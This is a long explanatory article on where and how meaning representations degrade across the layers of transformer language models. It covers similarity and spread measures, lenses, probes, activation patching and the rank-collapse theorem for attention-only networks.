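# Where and when representations of meaning degrade inside language models, and whether they can be repaired

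## What does it mean for a representation of meaning to collapse?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The model turns each piece of the text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and updates every vector once in each layer. It computes the probabilities from these vectors alone, so whatever it can use of the text's meaning must be in them. Researchers sometimes find that the vectors have gone wrong partway through the layers. The usual causes are misspelled or very long input, a language with little training data, weights stored with fewer bits, and further training of a finished model.

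"Collapse" and "degradation" are the common words for this, and papers apply them to at least four different things. One of these, in its extreme form, makes a reliable answer impossible. Another turns up in perfectly healthy models. (The similarly named "model collapse", a decline in models trained on text that other models generated, is a separate subject.)

### One sentence through a transformer

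Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the design equation by equation. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Suppose this model receives the unfinished sentence "The river bank was".

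A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. Here we assume each word is one token. Each token's starting vector is its row in a table called the embedding matrix. At this point, "bank" has the same vector it would have in "The bank was closed".

Layer $l$ then updates the vector at each position $i$ in two steps, which *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) writes as

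$$a_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\le i}^{(l-1)})\big)$$

$$h_i^{(l)} = a_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(a_i^{(l)})\big)$$

The hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$ is the model's vector for position $i$ after layer $l$. Norm (normalization) rescales a vector to a standard size, so the next component's input depends mostly on the vector's direction and hardly on its length.

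Attn is attention, the only step at which information passes from one token to another. Llama 3 8B has 32 attention heads in each layer. For position $i$, every head computes a weight for each position up to and including $i$, and the weights add up to one. The head multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix and sums them in proportion to the weights. If a head at "bank" puts most of its weight on an earlier "river", it can add information that distinguishes a riverside from a lender. Because a position can't receive information from later ones, the hidden state at "bank" in "the bank of the river" receives nothing from "river", and a later position has to carry the combined meaning.

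The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It expands the vector to 14,336 numbers, applies a non-linear function and reduces the result back to 4,096.

The plus signs in the equations are the skip connections, which add each layer's output to the old vector instead of replacing it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the running sum at each position the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. But space in the stream is limited. By their count, halfway through a typical 50-layer model, the layers so far contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

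*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) also states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate across layers and positions. So if a distinction is gone from the hidden states at every position after layer 20, layers 21 to 32 cannot recover it from the input, and at best can predict it from patterns stored in the weights. Attention may still retrieve the distinction from another position if only one has lost it.

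After the last layer, the model normalizes the hidden state at the final position ("was") and multiplies it by an output matrix. This gives a score, or logit, for each of the 128,000 tokens, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. "Muddy" should get a sizable share of the probability. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

### What the vectors hold, and at what depth

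The claim that the hidden state at "bank" represents a riverside can be weak or strong. The weak claim is that someone can recover this fact from the vector, for instance with a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states. The strong claim adds that later layers use the information, so altering that part of the vector would alter the continuation. The weak claim can hold without the strong one. *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which probes recovered information that played no causal part in the output. Neither claim settles whether a model understands rivers. "Meaning" can refer here to the differences in sense on which a correct answer depends.

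A hidden state also holds information about more than its own word. *Rep2Text* (2025) trained a system to reconstruct whole passages from one vector, the last token's hidden state at layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B. Word overlap with the original was about 0.60 for 8-token passages and about 0.36 for 64-token ones, while the general topic stayed fairly easy to recover. So wording normally becomes harder to recover from a single state as passages get longer, and that alone is not a failure.

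As depth increases, a language model's layers shift from processing the input to forming the output. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) tested models of up to 6.9 billion parameters by deleting single layers and swapping neighbouring ones. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their prediction accuracy, though interfering with the first layer was catastrophic. The paper proposes four stages. Early layers join word fragments and neighbouring tokens into units, and the next layers build features of those units. Past the midpoint, layers turn the features into candidate next tokens, and the last few layers sharpen the choice.

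*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traces the joining of word fragments in Llama 2 7B to layer 1, where attention passes along a signal from a word's earlier fragments and the MLP combines it with the last fragment. Haim and McNamee studied the later shift towards output in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using calendar questions of the form "Four months from May is". Pushing the hidden state of the starting month towards another month swayed the answer in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In the last third, pushing was effective at the final position instead.

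These are averages with fuzzy borders, as Lad and colleagues warn, and they depend on what one measures. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested the models on the MMLU exam in several ways. Only the earliest layers seemed to matter when they scored the likelihood of the answers, but removing middle and deep layers also did substantial harm when the models had to generate their answers. Some of the robustness that Lad and colleagues found may therefore come from testing one next token at a time. The task matters too. In *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), an error detector did best on reasoning when it took the middle third of the layers as input, and best on facts when it took all of them.

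It also matters which version of a model a study examines. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) transferred hidden states between the two versions. States from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse transfer often failed, so a finding about a base model may not hold for the assistant built on it. Studies differ in which version they use. Meyer and Buys (2026) used only base models in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* because they wanted to continue the pretraining. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) compared five models in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, four of which are assistants.

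### Four things that go by the name of collapse

**Different inputs can produce nearly the same vector.** A user might ask a chatbot how many ones there are in a row of fifty, then add a one and ask again. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that the final vectors for two such sequences get arbitrarily close as the row grows, provided that the influence of position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, the gap was near the limit of machine precision at around 50 repeated digits. Once the stored vectors are identical, the model must give both questions the same answer probabilities and cannot reliably get both right, which is a stricter consequence than any other use of "collapse" has.

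Exact coincidence seems very rare outside such special input. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard training, different prompts almost surely yield different last-token states. They also compared these states across about five billion pairs of sampled prompts, mostly ordinary web text and code, and found no match. Their findings are compatible with the result of Barbero and colleagues, which concerns increasingly long, repetitive sequences and numbers of finite precision.

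Two representations can also be nearly identical without coinciding exactly. *TIDE* (2026) reports that exchanging one token for a similar one in a template sentence, such as one number for another, barely changed the hidden states of a small Llama model at most depths. "The train leaves at 7" and "The train leaves at 8" would be such a pair. A small gap makes the model more likely to confuse the two times, but whether it does depends on what later layers do with the gap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance that Nikolaou and colleagues found between any two prompts was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last, though part of that growth is just scale, since vectors tend to get longer with depth.

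*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) ran a few hundred everyday requests and encyclopedia passages through eight ordinary working models. In all eight, most of the variation among the middle-layer vectors lay along a small share of the available directions. A few directions can be enough to tell inputs apart, just as one coordinate is enough to tell apart houses on a straight road. The answers suffer only if the unused directions would have carried something the task needed.

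Papers often fail to distinguish between the uneven use of dimensions and vectors being nearly the same. Meyer and Buys use "collapse" for high cosine similarity, which means that vectors point in roughly the same direction, and "anisotropy" for the uneven use of dimensions. Their training runs show that one can change without the other. A penalty on similarity lowered the average final-layer cosine similarity of Qwen3 8B by 0.69 but left its score for even use of dimensions unchanged. They also note that earlier work disagrees on whether improving either one improves performance.

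When someone types "Waht is the captial of Frnace?", the tokenizer splits the misspelled words into different fragments from the correct spellings. The hidden states therefore start out different from those of the clean question, and they may or may not move back towards them. "Distortion" is a better word for this than "collapse", since the vectors can move a long way and still be distinct from one another.

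How far noise moves a model's internal states is a poor guide to whether it still answers correctly, at least when comparing models. When Labiosa and colleagues added typing noise to arithmetic problems, the final-layer states of Llama 3 8B ended up four to five times as far from the clean ones as those of Phi-3.5, a smaller model from Microsoft. Yet Llama kept 87 to 90 percent of the answers it had right on clean text, while Phi kept only 60 to 72 percent. Garg and Beck (2026) found in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* that models often answer correctly from damaged prompts. In early layers, restoring clean vectors at the damaged words had the largest effect on the answer, while in late layers nearly all the effect came from the position that produces the answer. Some displacement is also desirable, because a model asked to proofread the question needs to retain the fact that "captial" is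 misspelled.

**The information is there, but the answer does not reflect it.** Suppose a model wrongly judges whether two emails were written by the same person, although a probe on its hidden states separates same-author pairs from different-author pairs quite well. The representation has not collapsed. The error comes from how later computation uses the vector, so a repair would have to change that use rather than restore the information. This conclusion depends on the probe, though, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

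A probe can also suggest that information has been lost when it is still there. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes trained on a base model did worse on its post-trained version at the position where the model produces its answer, and increasingly so with depth. The same happened when probes trained on the post-trained version were applied to the base model. Probes trained afresh on each version still found the information, which had moved to other directions.

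### Condition, depth and comparison

The claim "meaning collapses at layer 20" can be tested only if it specifies the suspected cause of the damage and the undamaged vectors to compare against. For typing errors, the natural comparison is the same question without the errors. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) compares problems with reworded versions that keep the meaning, and looks for the first layer at which the model's intermediate predictions diverge. In Mistral 7B, this was on average layer 9.1 when the final answer changed and layer 11.6 when it did not. When the suspected cause is low-precision weights, the input stays the same and the comparison is the undamaged model. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026), for example, compares 4-bit and 2-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the full-precision original. A language with little training data has no undamaged version, so Meyer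 and Buys compare it with languages that have more data.

Without the comparison, a measurement can suggest the opposite of what is happening. In the Gemma models that Meyer and Buys examined, the gap between languages with much training data and those with little persists in the final layers, even though cosine similarity improves there, which on its own would look like recovery. Similarly, a low count of directions at layer 16, one of the narrow middle layers, is evidence of damage only if the same model has a higher count there on input it handles well.

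The same layer number can fall at different relative depths in different models. Layer 20 is nearly two thirds of the way up Llama 3 8B but less than a sixth of the way up the largest Llama 3, which has 126 layers. Each layer also has one hidden state per token, and these states can change separately. In *Represented but misread*, post-training left the states at the words of the text largely unchanged but reorganized those at the answer position. A claim about a layer should therefore also specify the token position.

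## How is degradation measured and traced to a layer?

Researchers look for damage in a layer by calculating how its vectors spread out, comparing them with the vectors from an undamaged run, or decoding them into words or properties. They need these methods because the numbers in a hidden state are unlabeled, so reading them doesn't reveal damage. Researchers can also overwrite a vector in the middle of a run and check whether the answer changes, which is the only one of these methods that tests whether the model uses the vector.

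### How widely the vectors spread

The most common score is mean pairwise cosine similarity. For $N$ pairs of hidden states at layer $l$, it is

$$\mathrm{CosSim}(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(i,j)} \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}$$

Meyer and Buys sample 1,000 pairs of tokens per layer and average the cosine similarity between the two vectors in each pair. Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite, regardless of length. An average near 1 means nearly all the vectors point the same way.

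The average cosine doesn't reveal how many directions the vectors use. For that, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, designed a score that depends only on variance. It takes a cloud of vectors with $d$ dimensions and rotates it so that the first axis follows the greatest variance, the second axis the greatest remaining variance, and so on. The next step rescales the list of variances $v$ to length $\sqrt{d}$, which gives $\hat v$, and measures how far $\hat v$ is from a list of ones, the perfectly even case:

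$$\delta = \frac{\|\hat v - \mathbf{1}\|}{\sqrt{2(d-\sqrt d)}}, \qquad \mathrm{IsoScore} = \frac{\big(d-\delta^2(d-\sqrt d)\big)^2 - d}{d(d-1)}$$

Some algebra turns this into a much simpler expression:

$$k = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IsoScore} = \frac{k-1}{d-1}$$

Here $k$ is an effective number of dimensions. If two of nine dimensions have equal variance and the rest have none, $k$ is 2 and the score is 1/8. If points in a plane have variances of 75 and 1 along the two axes, $k$ is 1.03, so the points lie almost on a line.

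Matrix entropy is a similar count. Put the hidden states in a matrix $Z$, one per row, and take the squares of its singular values, which are also the eigenvalues of the table of dot products $ZZ^\top$. Divide each by their total to get shares $p_i$ that add up to one. The entropy is

$$S_1(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

This entropy is low when a few directions dominate, and its exponential is again an effective number of directions. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) calculate it in two ways in *Layer by Layer*. Prompt entropy uses the token vectors of a single prompt as rows, so a low value means that the vectors within that text have little variety. Dataset entropy uses the average vector of each prompt as a row, so a low value means that the averages of different texts have little variety. Dataset entropy is therefore the first measure to check if the concern is that a model will confuse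 two questions.

*Does Representation Matter?* (2024) also describes collision entropy, the order-2 member of the same family as Shannon entropy, defined as $-\log\sum_i p_i^2$. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the Shannon version gives 1.38 effective directions and the order-2 version gives 1.22. If the hidden states average to zero, the order-2 count equals the $k$ in IsoScore.

Effective rank usually means the same calculation with the singular values in place of their squares. This gives small directions more weight, and the count in the example rises to 1.75. Skean and colleagues state as a theorem that effective rank never exceeds the exponential of $S_1$, but under the usual definition the inequality is reversed, as the example shows. Counts of directions from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula. Even then, a single token with a very large vector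 can lower the entropy. This matters for curves like the one in *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), where the entropy of Llama 3.1 8B starts high, drops sharply and peaks around layer 27.

### A shared offset can distort these scores

Take the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.8. Now give both a third coordinate of 10, so that they become (1, 0, 10) and (0.8, 0.6, 10). The difference between them is still (0.2, −0.6), with a zero in the new coordinate, but the cosine becomes

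$$\frac{0.8 + 100}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}} = \frac{100.8}{101} \approx 0.998$$

| Measure | Without the offset | With the offset |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the vectors | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| One minus cosine | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Effective directions, $\exp(S_1)$ | 1.38 | 1.01 |

If these are the states of two different words, they look collapsed, even though the original coordinates separate them as well as before. If they are the clean and damaged states of one word, the damage looks a hundred times smaller than it did before. Even completely reversing the original part, from (1, 0, 10) to (−1, 0, 10), produces a change of only 0.02 on a scale that goes up to 2.

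Real models have offsets like this. Rudman and colleagues found that the coordinates of GPT-2's average vector over a body of Wikipedia text ranged from −32 to 198. The offset also does the model some harm, since normalizing the example vectors to length 1 shrinks the gap between them from 0.63 to 0.06. But the next component's learned weights can amplify the gap again, so the cosine doesn't show whether the model can still use it.

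The remedy is centering, or subtracting the average hidden state from every vector. If the average over a large sample is (0, 0, 10), centering recovers the original pair and their cosine of 0.8. The sample must be large. If it contained only these two vectors, the average would be (0.9, 0.3, 10), and subtracting it would leave two opposite vectors, with a cosine of −1.

Centering makes particular pairs easier to compare, but it makes the mean cosine unreliable as a measure of spread. The mean cosine of a centered sample tends to be close to zero even if all the vectors lie on one line, because the positive and negative cosines cancel out. IsoScore avoids this problem because it depends on variances, which don't change when the same vector is added to every state. The choice of measure can change conclusions about depth. Earlier work used cosine to argue that deeper layers use space less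 evenly than shallow ones. Rudman and colleagues applied IsoScore to four small models, including GPT-2 and BERT, and found scores below 0.18 throughout and no significant decline with depth.

Researchers measuring damage also have to choose which model's average to subtract. Suppose low-precision weights shift every hidden state in the same direction. Subtracting the damaged model's own average from its hidden states removes this shift, so the damage doesn't show up in the measurement. The shift remains if the undamaged model's average is subtracted from both models' hidden states.

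### Comparing a layer with its undamaged version

For misspelled input, Labiosa and colleagues measure the distance at layer $l$ as

$$D(l) = 1 - \cos\!\big(\bar h^{(l)}_{\text{clean}},\ \bar h^{(l)}_{\text{noisy}}\big)$$

The bar denotes an average over all tokens of the prompt. Averaging allows comparison of the two prompts even when the misspelled one has more tokens, but it also dilutes local damage. If one state in fifty changes, the average moves by only a fiftieth of that change.

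The formula has no centering step, so the size of the shared offset affects the result. Part of the reported gap between Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5 could therefore come from a larger offset in Phi. The offset can also change with depth within one model. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B and dominate the variation from there on. Uncentered cosine distance can therefore fall at some layer even if no repair has occurred.

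Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares patterns of similarity among many examples. Run the same $N$ examples through the undamaged and the damaged condition, and put the hidden states at one layer into two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per example. Center every column. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. An equivalent method is to make a table of dot products between all pairs of examples for each condition and see how well the two tables agree. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between these tables. A value of 1 means that the examples relate to one another in the same way in both conditions, apart from a rotation and an overall change of scale.

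In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) chose a measure that ignores rotation, CKA, because they were comparing separately trained networks, whose coordinates have no common meaning. It matched corresponding layers of such networks where older measures failed. But within a single model, later layers depend on particular directions. If damage rotated all the states at layer 15, CKA between the original and damaged states would still be 1, even though layer 16 could no longer use its input. CKA also misses a shift common to all examples, since it centers each condition separately. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) compares runs of one model on the same question under different instructions, so it sensibly supplements CKA with cosine similarity and activation patching.

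High-variance directions also dominate CKA. Suppose the states vary along two independent directions with variances of 99 and 1, and damage completely erases the smaller one. CKA is still 0.9999, even if the model can no longer distinguish "leaves at 7" from "leaves at 8" because the erased direction was the one that separated them.

With few examples, ordinary CKA is high even for unrelated data. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximation for random matrices, which is $P/(P+N+1)$ when both matrices have $N$ examples and $P$ dimensions. With 500 examples and 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.89. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) reports a case in real models, with a CKA of 0.98 between blocks of a trained GPT-2 Large and blocks of a randomly initialized GPT-2 Small.

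The inflation comes from the diagonal of the tables, where each example is compared with itself. Debiased CKA leaves the diagonal out, and in tests by Murphy and colleagues it was about zero for random and for shuffled data. Noise can raise or lower ordinary CKA. Adding noise to language-model states raised the score in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), whereas *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that irrelevant noise can lower it between otherwise identical representations. A plausible explanation for both is that strong noise leaves each example similar only to itself, which raises the score if the other table also has a heavy diagonal and lowers it if that table has broad patterns instead. A simple check is to shuffle the rows of one matrix, which should make a meaningful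 score collapse.

Different kinds of change can also produce the same CKA. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) therefore uses several separate measurements. One is the angle by which the main directions turn from one layer to the next. Another finds each example's nearest neighbours in two adjacent layers and divides the number common to both sets by the number in either set. This neighbour measure works just as well for comparing a clean run with a damaged one, and it can detect local reshuffling that hardly affects the overall similarity. Its value depends on the number of neighbours counted, and it is noisy in small samples.

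### Reading predictions and properties from the middle layers

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, turns a hidden state into a prediction. It applies the model's final normalization and its output matrix $W_U$ to a middle layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h^{(l)}) = \mathrm{Norm}(h^{(l)})\,W_U$$

Multiplying the model's hidden state after layer 20 by its output matrix, at the last word of "The river bank was", gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. This calculation skips the remaining layers, 21 to 32. If "muddy" already ranks high, the model has mostly formed its prediction by layer 20. If "muddy" ranks low, the information may be missing, or the hidden state may hold it in a form that the output matrix can't decode.

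Unreadable states are common in early layers. In the example Belrose and colleagues show from GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. The lens also systematically favours certain tokens. At most layers of GPT-Neo, its average output differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family.

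Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a correction. It puts a learned linear map between the hidden state and the output matrix:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h^{(l)}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l)$$

The matrix $A_l$ corrects for directions that change meaning between layer $l$ and the last layer, and the vector $b_l$ stands in for what the skipped layers add on average. Training adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$, not the model, so that the result matches the model's final prediction on ordinary text. The tuned lens was much less biased and predicted better at every depth. A map trained on a base Llama also worked well on Vicuna, a chat model built from it.

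The map was trained on ordinary text, so when damaged input produces a badly distorted state, a poor reading may be due to the map rather than the state. Its target is the next token, so it can also miss information that the model needs only several words later.

Researchers can compare the lens outputs from a clean run and a damaged run with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $p$ and $q$ are the two probability distributions and $m$ is their average, then

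$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_t p_t \log_2\frac{p_t}{m_t} + \tfrac12 \sum_t q_t \log_2\frac{q_t}{m_t}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two predictions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. If the clean run gives "muddy" 90 percent and "closed" 10 percent, and the damaged run reverses this, the divergence is 0.53. The first layer where it exceeds a chosen threshold is taken as the layer where the predictions begin to differ. Unlike cosine distance, this measure responds only to changes that affect the predicted tokens, but it is subject to the lens's errors. In early layers, the divergence may be low because the lens assigns high probability to the same few tokens in both runs. At a misspelled word, it may be high only because the lens repeats the input.

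A probe doesn't have to predict a token. To test whether layer 12 distinguishes riversides from lenders, one collects hidden states at "bank" from many sentences, labels each with the correct sense, and fits weights $w$ and $b$ in

$$P(\text{riverside} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

on part of the data. Accuracy on the remaining sentences shows whether a single direction separates the senses. A failed probe doesn't prove that the distinction is gone, since a linear formula can't detect, for instance, that exactly one of two features is present. A successful one may rely on something that the model never uses, or on an accident of the sentences, such as their length. One way to find out is to remove the direction from the hidden states and see whether the model's answers change. Belrose and colleagues ran a test of this type on the tuned lens, and the directions that mattered most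 to the lens also tended to matter a great deal to the model.

### Changing a layer and watching the answer

Activation patching carries a hidden state from one run into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with two landmarks:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store its internal states.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in", and record its scores for "Paris" and "Rome".
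3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the state at one chosen place with the stored one. Record the scores again.

Let $\mathrm{LD}$ be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The effect of the patch is

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching, the patch has restored half of the lost preference for Paris. Zhang and Nanda prefer this measure to the probability of "Paris", which can fail to reveal components that make the correct answer less likely.

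The method of corrupting the prompt affects which layers appear to matter. A popular alternative to exchanging the landmark is to add strong random noise to its starting vectors. When Zhang and Nanda patched groups of five MLPs in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. The peak was two to five times as high as with exchanged landmarks, which produced hardly any peak. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, exchanging tokens gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state unlike any that real text produces, and they recommend exchanging tokens. Typing errors have an advantage here because a user might really write the corrupted prompt.

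Labiosa and colleagues use arithmetic problems that a model solves when they are written cleanly but fails when they contain errors. They run the model on the version with errors, insert the hidden state from the clean version at one layer, and count how many problems the model now solves. Two controls give the expected upper and lower limits. Patching every layer at once should restore all the answers, and patching with random noise should restore almost none. If noise restores many, merely disturbing the run is enough to fix some problems.

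The researchers accept a model's results as confirmed only if the all-layer patch restores at least 80 percent of the answers. Phi-3.5 reached 100 percent and Llama 3 8B 90 percent, but Qwen2.5 7B reached only 67 percent and Gemma 2 9B 60 percent. Low figures may occur because misspelled words split into more tokens, so the clean states have no exact counterparts in the noisy run. The larger Qwen2.5 14B passed with 85 percent, but random noise restored 20.5 percent of its answers, so a layer that restores 40 percent in that model is only about 20 points better than noise.

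Patching results plotted by depth are also easy to misread. If a patch replaces layer $l$'s output at every position with the output from the clean run, all later layers compute what they did in that run, so the next token is the same as in the clean run for any $l$. Results can differ between layers only if the patch covers just some positions or a single component, or if the model generates more than one token. In a long answer, each new token draws on the uncorrected states in the layers up to $l$. A late patch leaves more states uncorrected than an early one, which by itself could make early layers look more important.

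A successful patch shows that a clean state at the patched location is enough to restore the answer, but the error may have arisen several layers earlier. Patching also requires the clean prompt, which isn't available when a real user makes a typing error.

Ablation removes part of the model's computation instead of restoring it. In zero ablation of a whole layer, the layer adds nothing to the residual stream, so $h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)}$, and researchers measure how much worse the model's answers become. Lad and colleagues deleted layers this way. A single attention head or a direction within the hidden state can also be ablated.

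Zero may be a very unusual output for a layer. If a layer always adds roughly the same vector, later layers can come to depend on it, and setting the output to zero disrupts them even if that vector carries no information about the text. Replacing the output with its average over many texts keeps the constant part and removes only what varies. Both methods may still produce a combination of states that never occurs in normal use, so a large drop in accuracy shows that the model depends on the layer, but not that the layer holds the meaning.

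Model stitching tests whether one network can use the hidden states of another. It runs a text through the lower layers of model $A$, applies a simple map $T$, and passes the result to the upper layers of model $B$:

$$\text{output} = B_{>l}\big(T(A_{\le l}(x))\big)$$

Both models stay frozen while $T$ is trained. Two checkpoints of the same model can be joined without $T$. If the lower layers of a damaged checkpoint $A$, joined to the upper layers of the original $B$, answer well, then the lower layers of $A$ still produce the information that the upper layers of $B$ use. This suggests that the failure comes from the upper layers of $A$. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) also considers using the fit of a least-squares map from one network's states to another's as a similarity score, but a map that fits closely on average can still miss a small direction that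 the answer depends on.

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, use a method similar to stitching. They replace a few adjacent layers of a fine-tuned model with their versions from before fine-tuning, and measure how much the loss (the model's prediction error) rises. They repeat this with five models and five datasets, and find that each model's layers rank in much the same order across datasets.

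If a stitched model fails without a map, the information may be missing, or the two checkpoints may encode it in different directions. Adding a map can distinguish these cases, but a more flexible map can learn to do more of the missing computation itself. A linear map limits this risk, but it fails when the relationship between the two models' states isn't linear.

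## Why can stacked attention layers make different inputs look alike?

An attention head gives each token a weighted average of the vectors at the positions it can attend to, and these averages lie closer together than the vectors that went into them. A transformer repeats this step in every layer, so the tokens of a text would become indistinguishable if nothing counteracted this. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, Lee (2025) compares the process to stirring dollops of paint, which form swirls and then a single color. Long inputs cause a related problem, because one more token hardly changes an average over a thousand.

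### Averaging, layer after layer

A simple example has two tokens whose vectors are single numbers, 0 and 1. In every layer, each token's new value is 0.75 times its own value plus 0.25 times the other's. After one layer the values are 0.25 and 0.75, so they differ by 0.5. The difference halves in each later layer, and after ten layers it is about 0.001. The mean stays at 0.5.

In a decoder-only model, the first token can't receive anything from the second. Its value stays at 0 while the second token's value falls to 0.75, then to 0.56, and so on, approaching the first token's value. The collapse is slower, with a difference of 0.056 remaining after ten layers.

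A skip connection adds the old value to the average. In the two-way version, 0 and 1 then become 0.25 and 1.75. The difference grows from 1 to 1.5, but the mean doubles from 0.5 to 1, so the difference relative to the mean falls by a quarter. The same happens in each layer, and after ten layers the difference is about 58 and the mean is 512. Normalization makes the relative difference matter more than the absolute one.

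The example so far adds the averages unchanged, but a real head also multiplies them by a learned matrix, the value matrix, which can reverse the result. If it multiplies them by −0.5, the values after one layer with a skip connection are −0.125 and 0.625. The mean has halved, but the difference has fallen by only a quarter, so the tokens are now further apart relative to the mean. Whether stacked layers make tokens more alike therefore depends on the weights.

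### The theorem on pure attention

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, analyzed networks that consist of attention layers alone, without skip connections or MLPs. Put the hidden states after $L$ layers in a matrix $X^L$ with one row per token. If all tokens have the same vector, all rows are identical and the matrix has rank one, meaning that its rows lie along a single direction. Hence the name "rank collapse". The distance from this state is the size of the residual

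$$\mathrm{res}(X) = X - \mathbf{1}x^\top$$

where $\mathbf{1}x^\top$ is the closest matrix with identical rows. The theorem limits how large the residual can be after $L$ layers:

$$\|\mathrm{res}(X^L)\| \le c^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}}\,\|\mathrm{res}(X^0)\|^{3^L}, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and $\beta$ is an upper limit on the size of their weights. Each head computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, both with $d_{qk}$ entries. The attention between two tokens depends on the dot product of one's query and the other's key.

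Suppose $c$ is 1 and the residual starts at 0.5. The residual is then at most 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two and less than a hundred-millionth after three. This limit decays doubly exponentially, because its exponent grows exponentially with the number of layers.

The residual shrinks far more slowly in the two-token example because the attention weights are fixed at 0.75 and 0.25. A real head recalculates them from the vectors. The variation in weights between tokens depends on products of two differences between vectors, so halving the differences cuts this variation to a quarter. The layer then multiplies the variation by the differences once more, so it roughly cubes the residual. If the example recalculated its weights, they would move towards 0.5 and 0.5, at which point both tokens would receive the same average.

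The limit shrinks only if $c$ times the square of the starting residual is below 1. With $c$ at 1 and a residual of 2, the limit rises to 8 and then 512, so it doesn't guarantee collapse. In practice, Dong and colleagues saw collapse well outside the guaranteed range. They removed the skip connections from BERT, Albert and XLNet, three older language models, and ran them on excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. The relative residual fell rapidly with depth in all three. The MLPs didn't seem to prevent this, but without skip connections they received input unlike anything in their training.

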